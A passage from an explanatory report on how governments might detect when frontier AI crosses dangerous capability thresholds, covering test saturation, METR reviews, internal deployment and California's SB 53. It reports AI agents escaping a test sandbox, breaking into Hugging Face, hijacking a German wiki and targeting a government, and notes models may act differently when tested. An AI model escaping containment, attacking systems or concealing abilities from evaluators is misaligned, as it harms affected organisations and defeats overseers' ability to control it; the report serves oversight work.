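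The change could be a justified correction. A search engine might also "significantly help" someone, and a threshold that harmless systems can meet produces false alarms. It could also be normalisation, since the company changed its standard after a model had met the old one, and it benefits commercially from a looser standard. The French non-profit CeSIA, quoted by Bello, argues that a safety floor "that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor". Outsiders could tell which it was only if they could see how the model performed against both the old and new wording, and had reason to trust the tests.

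## Whether tests would show that a threshold had been crossed

Anthropic's rewritten weapons threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To test a model against that phrase, people have to turn it into a set of tasks, run the model on them, and decide whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. They can make mistakes at each stage, and several of the most likely mistakes make a model look weaker than it is.

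### From a test to a finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, which it calls "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

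OpenAI can't find out by having a model attack a real power grid, so testers use substitutes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by writing good instructions, supplying software tools and allowing plenty of computing time. They score the attempts, and the company uses the scores and its experts' opinions to judge whether the model meets the definition.

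A success is more informative than a failure. Breaking into a well-defended system shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked the right tool or been unlucky. A model with a 14 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so even after 20 straight failures, testers cannot confidently exclude a success rate of 14 percent. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts could succeed with a much lower rate.

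### Ways to miss

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows differences between them or measures progress. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, has come close to this in less than two years. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The two figures are not strictly comparable because of the tools, but models have little room left to improve on the exam. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

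If a threshold lies above the hardest questions on a test, a model that gets full marks could be just below the threshold or far beyond it. A thermometer that stops at 40 degrees has the same limitation, because it gives the same reading for a fever of 40 as for one of 42.

Contamination causes the opposite error. If the questions or answers leak into a model's training data, the model may remember them, and its score will overstate its ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, and secret question sets run by organisations outside the AI companies. However, changing the questions often makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

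Weak elicitation is harder to spot, since a poor result looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Even good elicitation can go out of date, because someone may later write better "scaffolding" (the software that gives a model its tools and memory and divides up its work) that lets the same model do more.

More computing power can have a similar effect. A model that succeeds at a task in 2 percent of attempts will probably fail every time if testers give it five attempts. If a user pays for 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This matters most for tasks like hacking, where the user can tell immediately which attempt worked.

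Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI acknowledges this as a limitation of its behavioural tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon measure uses hours instead of marks, so in principle it has no maximum score. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the length of the task:

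chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model may finish a five-hour task in minutes, so h does not measure how long the model works.

Time horizons rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

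The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. At one doubling every seven months, METR's uncertainty about this one model equalled about two years of progress. The interval also includes GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours.

The interval is so wide because METR has too few long tasks. Its set has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours (METR, 2026). When a model succeeds at most of the long ones, few tasks remain to show the length at which its success rate drops to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's review of early 2026, adds that estimates of how long a person would need were more often guesses for long tasks.

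The trend over several years is still clear, because these errors are small compared with a rise from seconds to hours. The measure is much less useful for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggested that governments reassess their plans when AI first completes a multiweek software project on its own. Two weeks of work takes about 80 hours, and METR's longest task took under 30, so these tasks could not have shown directly that AI had reached that point. Newer models are stronger than Opus 4.6, so the problem will have grown unless METR has added much longer tasks.

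### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If ability grows steadily, testers can watch a model family approach a threshold. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities do not grow this way. On tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, small models got almost nothing right, but performance rose sharply once models passed a certain size. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

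*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that when abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, the suddenness often came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic test that gives a mark only when every digit is right can hide years of improvement. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. Raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% would raise its success rate on the whole task from about 11% to about 60%.

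| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each digit of a sum can rise smoothly while its rate of fully correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sharp jump became a gradual improvement. They also examined BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under one of two metrics.

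Later work restored some support for Wei. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models did no better than chance on some tests until their average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This held even when the scoring gave partial credit.

For a government, the right column of the table usually matters more, because an attacker gains little from a break-in that fails at the ninth step of ten. A smooth rise in the left column can be a sign that the right column is about to change, but only if testers record partial progress and not just passes and failures.

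AI models' scores on hacking tests can rise sharply within months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If every exercise had ten equally difficult steps and a model had to complete them all, raising accuracy per step from about 88 to 97 percent would be enough to produce that increase. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also built for programming, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

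Other results from 2026 suggest that progress comes in uneven steps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi judges the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to have been as large as several ordinary releases combined. Another example is the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 had made a median forecast that this could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and could not be more precise because the model had nearly saturated their tests.

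None of this settles the original dispute, which was about models that differed mainly in size, because companies now also change their training methods between models. But a jump can catch a government unprepared whatever its cause. If a new model can improve on the last by as much as several releases usually do, a safety margin based on the average release is too small.

### The survey of 16 employees

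Companies have to reach a conclusion about a model's risks even when their tests can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

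The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The three-month window was sensible because it allowed for some of the ability that better tools might add. Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

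METR found several faults in this. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one had not answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

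The wording may have influenced staff too. They read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the threshold had been crossed, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge the question well, because its own trials had shown how poorly developers estimate the effect of AI on their work.

Anthropic's survey asked about replacing researchers completely, so even if it had been done perfectly, it would have missed partial automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the research directions.

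METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Both are reasonable evidence, but a government deciding whether a model is safe to release could not use the second, because it exists only after a release. METR published its review in May, and by then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

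### From proof to "cannot rule out"

An alternative is to act when nobody can show that a model is still below a threshold, rather than wait for proof that it has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. Axios reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "High" hacking ability, the level below Critical.

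On 7 August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its top level, Critical. After a few days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Observation and interpretation took days, compared with six months in the invented example at the start.

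OpenAI responded before it knew whether Astra met the definition. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes further measures, which were also a response to the Hugging Face incident. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

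The expense of delays and extra computing is some reason to think that OpenAI meant what it announced. A sceptic could still call the announcement advertising, since it tells customers that the next model is very powerful.

A "cannot rule out" finding gives a government a different kind of evidence from a demonstration that a model has the ability. The table shows the probability that the model has the ability after each kind of finding, assuming the same 5 percent base rate as the earlier examples.

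| Finding (invented figures) | Made if the ability is present | Made if it is absent | Probability after the finding | Probability if testers do not make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We have shown that it can" | 40% | 1% | 68% | 3% |
| "We cannot rule it out" | 95% | 40% | 11% | 0.4% |

A demonstration is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but in this example testers would miss the ability in 60 percent of the models that have it. Failing to rule the ability out raises the probability that a model has it to only 11 percent. Under the cost-loss rule, that may justify tighter security and more tests, but not a national ban. The lower standard of proof is most useful when testers can honestly rule the ability out, because the probability then falls to 0.4 percent (last column), far lower than if they have only failed to demonstrate it.

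Treating a model as possibly High when testers can't rule it out works only while they can still rule it out for some models. Once a company treats every new model this way, the label no longer distinguishes one model from another, and officials need a higher threshold or a better test. The seven indicators of loss of control have a similar problem, because all of them have already appeared. OpenAI says it will revise its framework to reflect the abilities of future models, and it would help if the new version included a threshold that testers could still show some models hadn't reached.

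### METR's reviews of the August report

The Next Web reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated and no longer registered improvements. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic as growing less certain about the risks of autonomous AI. The remaining tests did not always give consistent results. An internal model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On a general index of ability, it led by only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

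METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. The first concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training.

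Their conclusion therefore depends on somebody noticing when the models' abilities stop being limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations the possibility that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

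The second part concerned automated research, and METR had much more access. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two "plausible".

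METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is supposed to give notice before the danger is serious, but the review reported this uncertainty nearly four months after mid-July.

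More data might not have produced a clear answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check which end of the range is more accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

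## What stays inside the companies

METR could examine Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access. A government without that access usually learns of a new model when the company announces it, and by then the company's staff may have been using the model for months. Using a model for the company's own work, before or without releasing it, is called internal deployment.

### Models at work before release

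OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. The gap is harder to measure for recent models, because companies decide whether to publish when internal use began. OpenAI's staff were already using Astra on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September, so the delay visible to outsiders was less than six weeks. The full delay also includes the time OpenAI had used Astra before the announcement.

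Outsiders have learned of other models through accidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol was among those that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted this a day after disclosing that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In October, as Bello notes, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that "an internal frontier model" had produced. Anthropic also had an internal model in August that was better than Mythos 5 at substituting for its researchers. It seems to be normal for a leading company to have a stronger model than the one it sells.

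News of what these systems do can take even longer to become public. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in May 2026, and the public heard about it in September. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly knew for months and disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers had.

A government that tested every released model could still miss the riskiest version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies configure internal models differently from released ones, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full hacking ability.

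### Why AI research needs no release

A model that can do AI research is useful to its developer before any customer can use it, whereas a model that could help an amateur make a weapon is most dangerous once amateurs have access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Bello cites a September paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that this automation could happen "without external visibility".

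The company may have a reason to hold such a model back, since competitors could use a released version to speed up their own research.

Research done by AI models may also leave little for outsiders to see. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while only a few can run it. A model that can do research could therefore discover better training methods without a new training run on that scale.

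Faster research would also mean that any reporting delay left governments further behind. If AI doubled the pace of progress, a government that heard about models six months late would be as far behind as one that heard a year late at the old pace. In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies warn that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter.

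### What companies must report

Some governments have narrowed what they require of AI companies. Bello notes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order requiring companies to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. China's final 2023 rules on generative AI exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered.

As of December 2026, the main reporting duties are in European, Californian and New York rules.

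| Rule | Who reports what | When | To whom | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models whose training exceeds 10²⁵ operations notify the EU of the model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will | European Commission | Probably not, if the model never goes on the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it send safety reports on models and reports of serious incidents | By release for models; 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office | Mainly covers models on the market |
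| California's SB 53: incidents | Developers of models whose training exceeds 10²⁶ operations report "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |
| California's SB 53: internal use | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
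| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers report safety incidents and send periodic private reports | 72 hours for incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, in the periodic reports |

A company planning a large training run knows roughly how much computing power it will need, so the EU notification may reach the Commission before training ends. But the duty to notify is tied to the European market, and a company can use a model for its own research without selling it there. The code of practice adds detail, though Bello points out that it lets each company define its own risk tiers. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to dangerous models.

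New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes the clearest existing duty to report internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a secure portal for the quarterly summaries. Under the law, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, only staff with a specific need to know may access them.

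Even with quarterly summaries, the state may not hear about a model for three months if a company starts using it the day after sending one. The observation delay was the same in the invented example at the start, where a government with a complete plan had only one month to spare. The company writes both the assessment and the summary, and nobody has to audit either. The bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

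### The first test of California's law

In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents escaped from one company and broke into another. A state emergency official said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, though it should have been an easy case for an incident-reporting law.

Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in an evaluation. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law did not cover the German wiki hijacking either.

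Limiting reports to cases of serious harm spares a small office from trivial ones, but it defeats much of the purpose of a warning system. Officials would hear about damage but not about the near misses that might have helped them prevent it. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers at least had a record of damaged O-rings from flights that returned safely.

It is also unclear whether companies are following SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September the group made a similar accusation about Astra, saying OpenAI had not published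 risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

The public will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the versions for legislators and the governor may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. The emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The first is due on 1 January 2027 and may be very short, since so few incidents qualify.

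California may widen SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked for this in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November a state report recommended independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, broader incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research. These recommendations, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are not yet law.

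In *Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to start by collecting evidence. This is a good argument for a reporting law, but the law has to collect the evidence, and the state learned of the largest incident of SB 53's first year from the news.

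### How a computing threshold can miss a model

The EU and California both use computing power to decide which models to cover. This is convenient because a company can calculate it in advance, and it avoids disputes over test results. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

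Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, ten times the EU threshold. In about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 7 months at the faster rate, a company could train an equally able model while staying below that threshold.

People can also get better results from a finished model by running it for longer or letting it make many attempts, and neither adds to the total computing power used in training. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents with models below its threshold.

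For now, the leading companies train their strongest models with enormous amounts of computing power, so the thresholds probably cover most of them. The thresholds are more likely to miss a smaller company that reaches the same ability a year or two later. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that covering only the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only large models.

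A government could lower the threshold each year, but the threshold would then cover more and more harmless models. It could instead require reports on any model that matches the test results of one already above the threshold. That would tie the reporting duty to what a model can do, but it would depend on tests where models are approaching the maximum score.

### Employees as a source

Employees can tell a government about a model that no law obliges the company to report. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something strange while working on an ordinary product might not be covered. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments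 for narrowing who qualifies.

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who says the law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company. It does not protect those who go to the press or a private safety group, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't.

This distinction became important after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry.

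OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect from theft.

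The researchers give a different account. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni says the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In their joint letter, the three say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and they deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

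OpenAI has not published the details that would show which account is more accurate. Both could be partly right, because someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to help an inquiry succeed. The uncertainty may itself discourage warnings, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with outside auditors are safe, and some may decide to have none. The researchers say that their colleagues are already afraid to speak, though the researchers are not neutral. OpenAI could reduce the fear by stating exactly what staff may share with an auditor.

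The outside inquiry was also limited. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs in August, and a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) calls the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released them.

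### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of a model's safeguards can help people get around them, and a description of where its files are stored can help people steal it. Competitors could also copy a research method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Charnock and colleagues, who want companies to disclose more, weigh the risks for each kind of information they recommend disclosing.

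Holding a model back can be a safety measure, since it gives the company time to test the model and others time to fix the software the model could attack. A rule that penalised long gaps before release could push companies to release models too soon. Early claims about a model may also be wrong. On the advice of its collaborators, OpenAI released roughly half of its October mathematics results without confirming them.

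These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they have less force against a confidential report to a government. Most of what officials need to know, such as whether a model exists, what it can do and whether it is doing research, would be of little use to a thief. Companies can still reasonably worry that officials will leak the information or hackers will steal it. Under SB 53, officials have to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on. This requirement protects the companies, but it could also keep a warning from the people who should act on it, as the Navy's secrecy did before Pearl Harbor.

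### Countries without a frontier company

Most governments have no leading AI company within their borders, so they can't summon the companies' executives or easily demand their records. US agencies can test some models before release under a voluntary framework. Other countries depend on what companies and the US government choose to share. Around the start of October, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". In one case, its agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time.

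Bello argues that Canada and Europe need to be able to see models they cannot access. The Finland-Norway call proposes that states meet when AI crosses a capability threshold, but they can't do that unless they have agreed on the threshold and know when a model reaches it. Even people with access to a model may disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

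Bello wants Canada and the EU to use their Montreal summit to jointly demand visibility into AI companies. They could have more influence together than alone, because few companies would want to lose both markets. The EU could, for example, require any company selling there to report every frontier model it uses, including those it never sells. A company might refuse, or sell only its older models in Europe, and officials would have difficulty checking whether its list was complete. They would still learn more than they do from a law that applies only once there is a product. A company that submitted a false list would also take a legal risk, particularly if an employee could safely report it.

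## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A government could have a complete list of a company's models and still not know how much of the company's research those models are doing. Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. Better models could speed up research, which would produce still better models sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this loop could compress many years of progress into months.

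If AI speeds up AI research, governments would have less time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability is three years away at the old pace of research. If research runs twice as fast, the ability arrives in 18 months. If the pace also doubles again after each year's worth of progress, the three years of work take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the ability arrives in ten and a half months.

Sarma and colleagues describe three views of how quickly AI could speed up AI research. Some researchers expect it to speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others think years of progress could happen in months inside a company, before outsiders notice. A third group expects hardware, data or diminishing returns to limit the pace, however much of the research AI does. The best evidence for deciding between these views is in the companies' records.

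### What the companies have measured

Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the estimate in September. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models judged how much of it Claude led, which may have made the figure too high. But if the rating method stayed the same, the February figure would have been inflated too, so the rise is better evidence than the level. The estimate doesn't measure how valuable the work was or whether it went faster than it would have with people in charge.

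OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the success rates of the company's agents on research tasks generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. An AI agent rated the attempts. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes some of the most open-ended research. The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The rise would understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegated harder tasks in July than in January, and overstate it if they had learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

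Humans still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Other measures mostly count activity. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so it did not save the company four years.

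METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. If AI finishes a task in a tenth of the time, but nobody would have bothered with the task before, the speed gain is large but the value gain is small.

Staff estimates do not settle how much AI is speeding up research. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 METR trial cited by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since. A later trial probably underestimated their benefit because it was missing many of the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most (METR 2026).

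### From more automation to faster progress

If research is a chain of steps and AI does half of the work instantly, the research goes only twice as fast, because people still need as long as before for the other half. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, saying that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Each of OpenAI's experimenters ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI agents cannot be the only reason for the record.

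Progress might not speed up even as AI automates more of the research. Sarma and colleagues point out that greater automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace, since discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model to relate researchers' speed to overall progress. Capability grows because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate at which they improve the methods. If better methods also account for half of all progress, the result is:

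pace of progress = ½ + ½ × √(how many times faster researchers work)

| Researchers' speed | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1× |
| 4× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 2× |
| 25× | 3× |
| 100× | 5.5× |

On these assumptions, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would speed up progress by about 50 percent. Cotra thinks it would take a four- to ninefold gain to double the pace, and perhaps a tenfold gain to keep it doubled as discoveries get harder.

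Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar estimate, that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. But it quotes Anthropic as saying that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what the company observed. An official who hears that AI has made researchers four times as productive could therefore conclude that the pace has nearly doubled or hardly changed.

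### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR avoided this problem by measuring the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale.

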